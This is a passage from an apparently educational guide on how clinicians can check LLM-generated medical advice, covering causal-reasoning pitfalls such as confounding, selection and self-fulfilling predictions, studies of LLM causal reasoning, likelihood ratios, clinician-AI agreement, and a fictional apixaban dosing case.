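Guidelines sometimes contain mistakes, and an LLM can quote those mistakes accurately, so Chanda and colleagues go too far in arguing that no source can truly support a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues used a small language model to compare about 57,000 statements in guidelines from 2015 to 2025 with the titles and abstracts of the articles they cited. The model flagged about 5% of the statements as contradicting the cited article. Two reviewers examined 100 of those and confirmed 32, which suggests that one or two in every 100 guideline statements contradict an article they cite, not counting any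 that the model missed.

One guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery. But the small randomized study it cited found no lasting benefit during those 12 weeks. Suppose an LLM repeats the guideline's statement to a surgeon and cites the guideline correctly. The answer passes the first two steps of the short check because the guideline exists and makes the claim. The third step might not catch the error either, since the LLM may never have had access to the original study.

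The surgeon would find the mistake only by opening the study behind the guideline. That is hardly worth doing before encouraging a patient to do gentle exercises, which are unlikely to do harm and may help in other ways. But if the surgeon is considering postponing the operation to fit in an exercise program, the patient could spend extra weeks in pain for a benefit that the cited study didn't find. In that case, the surgeon should read the study and look for others, since the claim could still be true even though the guideline cites the wrong evidence for it.

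## Checking the causal reasoning: whether the action would change the outcome

A risk score estimates what will happen to a patient. A clinician choosing a treatment needs to know what difference it would make, and most scores contain no information about that. A high sepsis score may be a good reason to worry about a patient, but it doesn't show that a particular drug would help them. An LLM's written advice has the same weakness when it recommends changing one thing to change another because the two occur together.

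### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of a treatment

Statisticians write the two kinds of prediction differently.

P(Y | X) is the probability of outcome Y among patients with features X. If X is being 70 years old with pneumonia and Y is death within 30 days, P(Y | X) is the share of such patients who die within 30 days under whatever care their doctors give them.

P(Y | do(T), X) is the probability of Y if doctors gave treatment T to every patient with features X, including those they would normally have left untreated. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks something that a person sets, as opposed to something a researcher merely observes. A clinician needs this figure twice, once for each option:

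Effect of treatment = P(Y | do(treat), X) − P(Y | do(don't treat), X)

A clinician can't tell from a single risk figure how much an action would change the outcome. Two patients may both have a 30% risk of dying, and a drug might halve that risk for one and not change it for the other.

### A treatment that looks harmful but helps

Suppose an LLM searches a hospital's records of 1,000 patients and reports that those with a certain infection died more often if they received a drug. It advises against the drug.

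| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Severe cases | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All cases | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

The LLM has reported the bottom row correctly. But the drug is associated with a lower death rate among both mild and severe cases. The overall figures show the opposite because doctors gave the drug to 400 of the 500 severe cases and only 100 of the 500 mild ones, so the treated group was sicker to begin with. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

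A causal diagram of this problem has arrows linking severity, drug and death. One arrow runs from severity to drug, because doctors give it more often to sicker patients, and another runs from severity to death, because sicker patients die more often. Severity is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. A third arrow, from drug to death, represents the effect the clinician wants to know. The bottom row of the table combines that effect with the association between drug and death that severity creates.

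To remove its influence, a researcher can standardize the figures, which means working out what would happen if all 1,000 patients got the drug and then if none did. Half the patients are mild cases and half are severe, so:

P(death | do(drug)) = (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 17.5%

P(death | do(no drug)) = (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 25%

The drug prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients, provided that severity is the only confounder. If doctors also tended to withhold the drug from frail patients, the true benefit would be smaller, and the table would not show this. A clinician who gets advice like this can ask why some of these patients got the treatment and others did not.

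Splitting patients into groups isn't always right, however. Suppose doctors had chosen who got the drug by tossing a coin, and nurses had recorded severity two days after the first dose. The same table would then suggest that the drug makes patients worse, since 400 of 500 treated patients became severe cases, compared with 100 of 500 untreated ones. Comparing patients of equal severity would hide that harm, and the bottom row would be correct. The numbers are identical in both cases, so the clinician has to find out when severity was recorded and how doctors chose whom to treat.

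Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) show in *The risks of risk assessment* that both mistakes occur with real models. One of their examples is PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a risk of 11%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. This difference is more likely to come from confounding than from harm caused by the tablets. Past episodes of high blood pressure lead doctors to prescribe the tablets and also raise the risk, but the model doesn't include them. The woman could easily mistake the lower figure for a reason to stop her tablets.

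In a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, current smokers seemed less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. The researchers had adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so they had probably removed part of smoking's harm from their estimate. They warned against interpreting the result as causal. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers in France still came close to leaving smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

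A randomized trial avoids confounding by assigning treatment at random, so the severity of a patient's illness doesn't affect who gets the drug. This is the main reason to trust a trial over a model's prediction when the two conflict, as they did for the physicians in the myeloma experiment. A model that uses ordinary patient records to predict "no benefit" is reliable only if its developers measured everything that influenced both the doctors' treatment choices and the outcome.

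A model could still help with a patient whom the trial excluded, but only if its developers designed it to predict the outcome under each treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues call these "predictions under interventions" and note that developers seldom make them. The documentation for such a model should name the treatments it compares and explain how the developers dealt with confounding. If the documentation reports only accuracy, the clinician should assume that the model predicts outcomes under past care.

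### Reverse causation and selection

An association can also arise because the supposed effect is actually the cause. Suppose an LLM's answer includes the claim that people who quit smoking within the past year have more lung cancer than people who still smoke. Some of them may have quit because of a cough that the cancer had already caused. The clinician can check for this error by asking whether the cancer began before the person quit. This can be hard to determine when a disease develops for years without symptoms before diagnosis.

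Selection is less obvious because it happens before anyone analyzes the data. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a model of COVID-19 infection built from phone app data. Suppose that people who rarely exercise are more likely to use the app, and so are people who have symptoms. Many of the app users who exercise often will then be there because they have symptoms. Exercise will therefore appear to raise the risk of infection among app users, even if it has no effect. Clinicians can check for this problem by asking how the patients got into the data.

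Hospital models often have a simpler selection problem. In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A review cited by van Geloven and colleagues found 58 studies of models that predict how ECMO patients will fare. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model might show that one ECMO patient is more likely to die than another, but it can't show whether either would do better without the machine.

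### Why asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia

Past treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe. In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts how one system learned that patients who also had asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

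The model correctly estimated P(death | asthma), the risk of death for patients with asthma given the care they usually received. The decision to send a patient home depends on P(death | do(treat at home), asthma), the risk if patients with asthma were treated at home. The records held little evidence about that risk because hospitals had usually admitted these patients. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed its prediction, and a doctor who followed it would have sent home some of the people who most needed hospital care.

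The researchers spotted the pattern because people could read that system's rules. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. They still chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, they could see and correct the error. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but could not tell what similar patterns remained.

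There were probably others. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to 14,199 of the project's patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. They suspected these patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage, apparently because doctors don't order it for people who look well.

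Researchers now cite the asthma case mainly as history, but developers still build models that ignore treatment. Doctors in the United Kingdom use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, to help decide who should take a statin. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. Someone may therefore have a low score partly because similar people later took the drug that the doctor is now thinking of withholding. Before using a low score as a reason to do less, a clinician should ask what care was given to the patients whose data were used to build the model.

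### How an accurate prediction can cause harm

A prediction can also help make itself true by changing the care patients receive. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor is growing. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them.

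But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients who were benefiting from it. The figures below are invented to fit this example. Each group has 100 patients, and radiotherapy is assumed to do nothing for slow-growing tumors.

| | Slow-growing tumor: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumor: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
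| Before the model: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After the model: only slow-growing tumors get it | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises. It rises because using the model changed who got treated, which moved the two groups' outcomes further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved and that nothing was wrong.

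A model can also appear to get worse because it is helping patients. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to everyone with a high risk score, fewer of those patients will die, and the score will predict deaths less accurately. Administrators might then withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, would give some warning in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive for six months, but only 30% did. The hospital might then update the model to predict 30%, which would make it accurate again but leave the harmful policy in place. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it hasn't improved treatment decisions. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or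 they changed treatment only where it made no difference.

Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Their simulations found harmful self-fulfilling predictions without extreme treatment effects, but they used no patient data, so they don't show how often such harm occurs. The conditions for it do exist, since doctors use the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If that rule excluded patients who had had a stem-cell transplant, their survival might fall further, and doctors could fail to notice when ECMO had improved enough to save them.

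A doctor can't detect this from a model's accuracy figures. When someone proposes withholding treatment because of a poor prediction, the doctor can ask whether the earlier patients died despite the treatment or without it. If they died without it, the prediction is not evidence that treatment is futile. The best test of the model would be a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

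### Stable hearing in a damaged ear

A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumor size for survival. It misleads when it doesn't reflect the outcome it stands in for. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* gives the example of silent cholesteatoma, which can grow for a long time without pain or dizziness and sometimes causes no symptoms even after it has eroded the base of the skull.

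A cholesteatoma, a growth in the middle ear, can destroy the small bones that carry sound, then fill the gap and conduct sound itself. Hearing tests can therefore give accurate, stable results while the damage continues. If an LLM recommends fewer visits because the patient's hearing is stable and the ear is dry, it has the facts in the chart right but wrongly treats stable hearing as a sign that the disease is inactive.

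When an output recommends doing less, the clinician can ask whether the disease could get worse while this measurement stays the same. Here it could, so the clinic should keep examining the ear or scanning it on schedule. If an output recommends a treatment, the clinician should ask whether anyone has shown that improving this measurement helps patients.

### Biological mechanism and trial evidence

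*Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* tells clinicians to use biological mechanisms as "the primary filter for clinical judgment". This works well for silent cholesteatoma, where clinicians can spot the error if they know how the growth conducts sound. It is risky as a general rule, because a treatment can have a convincing mechanism and still be wrong.

The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. CAST enrolled patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to keep taking it or switch to a placebo. Results published in 1991 showed that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide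 or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

If an LLM had recommended flecainide then, the advice would easily have passed a check for a plausible mechanism. Extra heartbeats were a warning sign, and flecainide and similar drugs did suppress them, but the drugs killed people. Reasoning from mechanism can also lead doctors to reject a good treatment. They once avoided beta blockers in heart failure because these drugs weaken the heart's contractions, until trials showed that the drugs prolong life in many of these patients.

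The framework's examples show how a plausible explanation can lower the standard of proof. The framework warns that tobacco and alcohol may account for an association between acid reflux and head and neck cancer. It applies much less scrutiny to a 61% higher risk of cholesteatoma in adults with chronic sinus inflammation, since inflammation could block the Eustachian tube and draw the eardrum inward. That explanation may be correct, but people who see a specialist about their sinuses may also be more likely to have their ears examined, so doctors would find more of the cholesteatomas they have. This evidence doesn't justify a surgeon promising that treating the sinuses will protect the ear.

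The framework's partial remedy is to compare rival explanations. If an LLM attributes a patient's recovered hearing to a drug's effect on the inner ear, the clinician might consider whether the brain has adapted instead. But both explanations could be wrong about the drug, because many people with sudden hearing loss recover without treatment. Only a comparison with untreated patients would show whether the drug made a difference.

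Reasoning from mechanism is easier to justify where there are no trials to consult. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026) argue for it in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*. A patient's blood pressure may collapse because of widened blood vessels, fluid loss, a failing heart or a blockage in the circulation. These causes need different treatments, and an intensive care patient may have several of them along with other diseases. No trial will match that patient closely, so the doctor has to reason about what is going wrong.

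They also illustrate how to use mechanisms to test an LLM's suggestions. A 74-year-old woman on a ventilator suddenly needs much more oxygen, and her team suspects a blood clot in the lung. An LLM suggests two rarer possibilities, an air bubble in the circulation and fragments of a tumor. The team checks whether the conditions for each are present. Nobody has recently moved or removed a central line or done anything else that might let air in, and she has no known cancer, so the team considers both unlikely and keeps its original plan. The mechanisms are useful because they lead to facts the team can check in a few minutes.

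Réa-Neto and Vieira are more cautious than the otolaryngology framework, writing that a plausible mechanism can support a hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, and that nobody has tested their approach. They would still have clinicians reject an AI output that is mechanistically implausible. The history of beta blockers suggests that clinicians should instead check an implausible output fully, and reject it only if they find no good evidence for it.

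When a good trial has tested the proposed action and measured an outcome that matters to the patient, its result should count for more than any mechanism. Mechanism can then help the doctor judge whether the result applies to this patient. For example, it may not apply if the kidneys clear the drug and the patient's are failing. Without a trial, the doctor may have to act on mechanism and any observational evidence. Starting with a reversible step is then safer, as is deciding in advance what would show that the explanation is wrong. These precautions have limits, since Réa-Neto and Vieira note that intravenous fluid may still harm a patient whose circulation improves after receiving it.

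### How well LLMs reason about causes

Clinicians might want an LLM to do this check. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical LLMs reason, describes their causal abilities as debated, but cites work in which GPT-4 could infer the direction of cause and effect well enough to help diagnose nerve pain. Three more detailed tests from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results.

*Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 and a small Llama model on 99 questions about common blood tests. Each model answered 33 questions about associations, 33 about the effect of an action, and 33 about counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the past had been different. A majority of the four medically trained raters accepted 60 of the 66 answers about actions, 54 of the 66 about counterfactuals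 and 45 of the 66 about associations. The abstract describes counterfactuals as the models' weakest area, although the counts are lowest for associations. It also gives o1's specificity as 0.93, but the results section gives 0.70.

Experts can agree with an AI's answer even when its causal reasoning is wrong. One question was how a 61-year-old woman's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, would change in the seven months after she quit smoking. Both models predicted a fall, because quitting improves the body's response to insulin. But people often gain weight when they quit, which can raise HbA1c. Raters who find the first mechanism convincing may accept the answer without knowing which effect is larger.

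Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* by simulating data, so they knew the true effects. They gave ten LLMs tasks built around known statistical pitfalls, including Simpson's paradox and selection bias. Only some of the tasks were medical. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the available points when it answered directly and 43% when it wrote code to analyze the data.

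Hints raised scores substantially. Without code, o4-mini earned 61% of the points on the easiest version of each task, which might name the confounder and ask the model to adjust for it. It earned 18% on the hardest version, which gave no hints. A clinician who suspects a confounder should therefore name it in a follow-up question rather than wait for the LLM to raise it.

In a separate demonstration, Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink's health effects, presenting the same data under two names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so it was right in only two. An LLM whose answers depend on names might also favor a drug with a good reputation.

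The third test concerned drug interactions in people with HIV. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026) had two LLMs write 60 yes-or-no questions, then asked seven models each question five times. Each model's answers were moderately to highly consistent, but less so for counterfactuals than for associations. Answers from different models agreed much less, and experts agreed only modestly with the LLMs' answers.

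In one question, a patient with tuberculosis took the HIV drug dolutegravir with the antibiotic rifampin and developed liver damage. The task was to decide whether the patient would have avoided the damage without rifampin. GPT-4o, which wrote the question, gave the answer as "yes". Another response was that nobody could be sure, because liver damage has many causes, including other medications. The researchers had asked for a yes or no and had to classify that response by hand, but a doctor should prefer it, because nobody can usually be confident about what would have happened to one patient.

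Newer models have surpassed those used in all three tests, so the scores are a poor guide to current tools. Better reasoning will help with some of these errors, such as overlooking a confounder that is plainly in the data, but it can't recover facts that nobody recorded. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that causal blind spots in prediction models are structural, and that more computing power won't remove them. Similarly, however well an LLM reasons, it can't determine from the table of 1,000 infections whether the drug helps unless it also has information about how doctors chose whom to treat and when severity was recorded.

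### Causal questions for the bedside

A clinician rarely has time to draw a diagram or standardize a table. These questions cover the errors most likely to change a decision:

- Does the output compare what would happen with and without the action, or does it only predict what will happen?
- Why did some patients in the data get this treatment and others not?
- If the predicted risk is low, did treatment keep it low? If it is high, did those patients go without treatment?
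- Has a randomized trial shown that the action improves something this patient cares about, or only a measurement?
- If the case for acting rests on a mechanism, what would the clinician expect to see by tomorrow if the mechanism were wrong?

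## Deciding what to do, with one case worked through

After the checks, a clinician can act on a recommendation, change it, get more information or a second person's opinion, or reject it. One output may contain several recommendations, and each needs its own decision. For example, an LLM might recommend the right antibiotic but for the wrong number of days.

A failed check removes a reason to follow the advice, but it doesn't show that the opposite advice is right. If an LLM invents a reference to support recommending a drug, the drug may still work.

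| Failed check | What it implies | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The advice may suit a different patient | Change the advice if a reliable source gives the correction, such as a dosing table. Reject it if the patient can't get the care it requires. |
| Definitions | The claim may be true of a different outcome or comparison | Restate the claim using what the researchers measured, then see whether it still supports the action. |
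| Evidence | The advice has no known support, though it may be right | Look for a better source or ask a specialist before acting. |
| Causal reasoning | The prediction may be accurate, but the action may not help | Keep the prediction as a warning, and look for evidence about the action. |

Réa-Neto and Vieira would reject any output that ignores a critical missing fact or conflicts with bedside findings. That is sensible when time is short, but with more time a clinician can supply the missing fact and ask again, or repeat the examination. A doctor who hears nothing wrong in a patient's lungs shouldn't dismiss an area that an AI marked on the X-ray for that reason alone, because pneumonia isn't always audible through a stethoscope.

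### How an AI finding changes the probability of a disease

If researchers have measured a tool's sensitivity and specificity, a clinician can calculate how much its finding should change the probability of a diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a sore wrist after a fall, and the doctor estimates from the history and examination that the chance of a fracture, called the pretest probability, is 10%. An AI system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% then marks a fracture on the X-ray.

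The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the system marks a broken wrist than an unbroken one:

Likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8

The doctor multiplies the odds of a fracture by this ratio. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 10% means odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111.

Post-test odds = 0.111 × 8 = 0.889

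Post-test probability = 0.889 ÷ (1 + 0.889) = 47%

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 100 have a fracture, and the system marks 80 of them. It also marks 90 of the 900 without one, so 80 of its 170 marks, or about 47%, are correct. This result depends heavily on the doctor's starting estimate. The same mark would raise a probability of 1% to only 7.5%, and a probability of 50% to 89%.

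If the system marks nothing, the chance of a fracture falls from 10% to 2.4%. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, advises clinicians never to treat the absence of an AI alert as evidence that a disease is absent. That is good advice when nobody knows whether the tool checked for the disease at all, but it is too strict for a tool with a known sensitivity that has processed the right image.

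Whether 47% is high enough to act on depends on the action. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe two thresholds, from a model that Pauker and Kassirer proposed in the 1970s. Below the testing threshold, further tests may do more harm than good. Above the treatment threshold, the clinician should treat without waiting for certainty, as doctors do when they give antibiotics for probable septic shock before the culture results arrive. Between the two, another test is worthwhile. If no further test is available, the treatment threshold is:

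Treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

Here, harm is how much the treatment hurts someone without the disease, and benefit is how much it helps someone with it. If a splint helps a person with a fracture 19 times as much as it bothers a person without one, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. A 47% chance of a fracture is well above that, so the doctor should apply the splint. An operation whose harm and benefit are equal has a threshold of 50%. Because 47% is slightly below that, the doctor should order a more detailed scan before considering surgery.

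The calculation goes wrong if the doctor's estimate and the AI's finding depend on the same information. In the wrist example they are fairly separate, because the doctor used the history and examination and the AI used the X-ray. But a sepsis score already includes the temperature and blood pressure that worried the doctor, so multiplying the odds would count them twice. Réa-Neto and Vieira also warn that an LLM's stated confidence is not reliably calibrated, so clinicians can't use it in place of a measured sensitivity and specificity.

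### When the clinician and the AI agree

Clinicians who treat an LLM's agreement as further evidence can also count the same information twice. In Réa-Neto and Vieira's example of the woman on a ventilator with a suspected clot in the lung, the team wrote in her record that its agreement with the LLM was not independent confirmation, because both had reasoned from the same information and assumptions. If a test result in the chart belongs to another patient, the clinician and the LLM can reach the same wrong diagnosis.

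Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure how often this happens. A hospital would record the clinician's diagnosis without AI, run the LLM on the same case, and compare both with a reference diagnosis. Their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases gives these results:

| | LLM right | LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

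Of the 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 95 and the LLM in 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). Both are actually wrong in 15, about twice as many, possibly because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues point to breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

In this audit, agreement between the clinician and the LLM would still be evidence that their answer is right. Suppose every case is a yes-or-no question, so two wrong answers always match. The clinician and the LLM agree in 860 cases and are wrong in 15 of those, or 1.7%, compared with 9.5% for the clinician alone. If their errors were unrelated, they would be wrong in 0.8% of the cases where they agree. But agreement is evidence only if neither has seen the other's answer, since content steering can also produce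 agreement.

Disagreement is a more useful signal. The clinician and the LLM disagree in 140 of the 1,000 cases, and the clinician is wrong in 80 of those. Amoei and colleagues advise sending such cases to an independent second clinician, who should ideally form a view before seeing either answer. A second LLM is probably a weaker substitute. In a comparison on 2,133 written cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than different LLMs' errors differed from each other.

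These percentages are only illustrative, since Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases. A clinician can still ask what information the AI used that they did not. The AI's agreement adds much less evidence if it used only the clinician's own summary than if it used a scan the clinician hasn't looked at. Feeling more certain after seeing the AI's recommendation is a poor guide to whether a decision is right. Greengrass cites a study of difficult eye cases in which clinicians' confidence rose with AI support even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

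### What to record

A quick review rarely needs its own note. After a targeted or full check, the clinician can write a few lines to show the next one how they reached the decision. The list below draws on advice from Réa-Neto and Vieira and from Greengrass, but no study has tested the list.

- The tool and its version, the date, and the question
- What the tool recommended
- The clinician's own view before reading the output
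- Any check that failed, and what the clinician did about it
- The decision, the reasons for it, the patient's wishes, and who is responsible
- What is still uncertain, and what should reopen the decision

The last item is easy to leave out. Greengrass warns that an AI handover summary can make a tentative diagnosis look settled if it drops the alternatives that nobody has ruled out. The clinician who takes over then has no reason to reconsider when a new result doesn't fit.

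Greengrass also wants clinicians to have a separate, protected record for learning, because they may hide their doubts if others can use the record to judge them. A patient's chart can't offer that protection, so the note should include only what affects the patient's care.

### An illustration: apixaban after a fall

The following case is fictional and is not treatment advice. An 82-year-old woman sees her doctor two weeks after falling in her kitchen. She didn't hit her head. A heart tracing shows new atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in which clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. She weighs 57 kg and takes tablets for high blood pressure. Her serum creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, is 0.9 mg/dL.

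A mistake could lead to a disabling stroke or a fatal bleed, so the advice needs a full check. Before opening the LLM, the doctor writes, "Probably needs an anticoagulant. Don't miss bleeding from the fall. Find out why she fell." An anticoagulant is a drug that makes blood clot less easily. The doctor then types in the patient's age, sex, diagnosis, fall, tablets and creatinine, but not her weight, and asks for ways to lower her risk of stroke and the arguments for and against each.

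The LLM recommends the anticoagulant apixaban at 5 mg twice daily because it "significantly lowers stroke risk". It also recommends stopping treatment if the patient falls again. The doctor also thinks the patient needs an anticoagulant, but both conclusions are based on the same facts, and neither takes her weight into account.

### The assumption check: her weight and the dose

The doctor starts with the sentence "This is right for my patient only if..." and soon reaches the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a label for each drug. For apixaban, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised in April 2025, gives 5 mg twice daily as the dose for most people with atrial fibrillation. The dose is 2.5 mg twice daily for those who meet at least two of three criteria:

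| Criterion | This patient | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 80 or over | 82 | Yes |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 57 kg | Yes |
| Serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL (133 µmol/L) or more | 0.9 mg/dL | No |

She meets two criteria, so the LLM has recommended twice the dose on the label. It could count only one from the information it had, and it should have asked for her weight. The doctor weighs her again because her weight is close enough to the limit that an old figure in the chart could lead to the wrong dose.

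Correcting the dose also changes which other drugs she can take. Some medicines, such as the antifungal itraconazole, raise the level of apixaban in the blood. The FDA label advises halving a 5 mg dose for people who take them, but avoiding the combination for people already on 2.5 mg. The doctor therefore asks about everything she takes. She takes none of the medicines that raise apixaban levels, but she has been using ibuprofen for a sore hip since the fall, and regular use would add to her risk of bleeding.

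### The definition check: what "significantly lowers stroke risk" means

The LLM's claim gives no comparator, time point or size of effect. The doctor finds two large randomized trials that supply them. *Apixaban versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Granger, Alexander and colleagues, 2011) reports the ARISTOTLE trial, which compared apixaban with the older anticoagulant warfarin. *Apixaban in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Connolly, Eikelboom and colleagues, 2011) reports the AVERROES trial, which compared apixaban with aspirin in people for whom drugs like warfarin were unsuitable.

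Both trials counted strokes together with systemic embolisms, which are clots that block an artery elsewhere in the body. The bleeding figures cover the time when patients were taking the study drugs.

| | ARISTOTLE | AVERROES |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Warfarin | Aspirin |
| Patients | 18,201 | 5,599 |
| Follow-up | 1.8 years (median) | 1.1 years (mean) |
| Stroke or systemic embolism per year | 1.27% with apixaban, 1.60% with warfarin | 1.6% with apixaban, 3.7% with aspirin |
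| Difference per 1,000 patients per year | About 3 fewer | About 21 fewer |
| Major bleeding per year | 2.13% with apixaban, 3.09% with warfarin | 1.4% with apixaban, 0.9% with aspirin |
| Difference per 1,000 patients per year | About 10 fewer | About 5 more |

The claim that apixaban "significantly lowers stroke risk" is true in both trials, but the absolute benefit is about six times as large against aspirin as against warfarin. Apixaban caused less major bleeding than warfarin, but possibly more than aspirin.

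The abstract of the AVERROES paper gives a smaller gap in bleeding than the table does, 1.4% with apixaban against 1.2% with aspirin. The abstract's figures include bleeds after patients stopped their tablets, while the table leaves out those more than two days after stopping. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the table's figures ran from 4% fewer bleeds with apixaban to almost two and a half times as many, so the trial can't rule out a substantial increase.

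The word "stroke" also needs checking, because it covers events with different causes. Most of apixaban's advantage over warfarin came from preventing strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, which occurred at 0.24% a year on apixaban and 0.47% on warfarin. Strokes caused by clots or of uncertain type occurred at 0.97% and 1.05% a year, a difference that chance could explain. The distinction matters for a woman whose doctor is worried about bleeding after a fall.

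She isn't taking warfarin or aspirin, and neither trial compared apixaban with no treatment. Connolly and colleagues state that aspirin lowers the risk of stroke in atrial fibrillation by about 20%. Without aspirin, the aspirin group's rate of 3.7% a year might therefore have been about 4.6% (3.7% ÷ 0.8). On that rough estimate, apixaban would prevent about 30 strokes or embolisms a year per 1,000 untreated patients.

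### The evidence check: whether the trials match her

Both trials exist and support the claim, so the doctor compares their entry criteria with the patient's chart. Participants needed at least one risk factor for stroke besides atrial fibrillation, and the patient has two, her age and her treated high blood pressure. These give her 2 points on the CHADS2 stroke risk score, about the average in both trials. She has no artificial heart valve or narrowed mitral valve, either of which could have excluded her from ARISTOTLE.

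Her creatinine of 0.9 looks normal, but small, elderly people can have a normal result despite weaker kidneys. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, which also uses age, weight and sex, puts her creatinine clearance at about 43 mL/min, a moderate reduction. Both trials excluded people below 25 mL/min, so she would have qualified. The label's dosing rule uses the creatinine level itself, so her reduced clearance doesn't count as a third criterion.

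She is older and much lighter than the typical patient in ARISTOTLE, where the median age was 70 and the median weight was 82 kg. So the doctor looks at the results for patients more like her.

| ARISTOTLE patients | Stroke or systemic embolism per year, apixaban and warfarin | Major bleeding per year, apixaban and warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Age 75 or over | 1.6% and 2.2% | 3.3% and 5.2% |
| Weight 60 kg or less | 2.0% and 3.2% | 2.3% and 4.3% |
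| Assigned the 2.5 mg dose or its matching placebo | 1.7% and 3.3% | 3.3% and 6.7% |

Granger and colleagues found no clear sign that apixaban's relative benefit depended on age, weight or dose. The results for the 2.5 mg dose are encouraging but imprecise, because that subgroup had only 831 patients and 34 strokes or embolisms. They also apply only to people who met the dosing criteria, so a doctor can't rely on them when prescribing 2.5 mg to a heavier patient because the patient seems frail.

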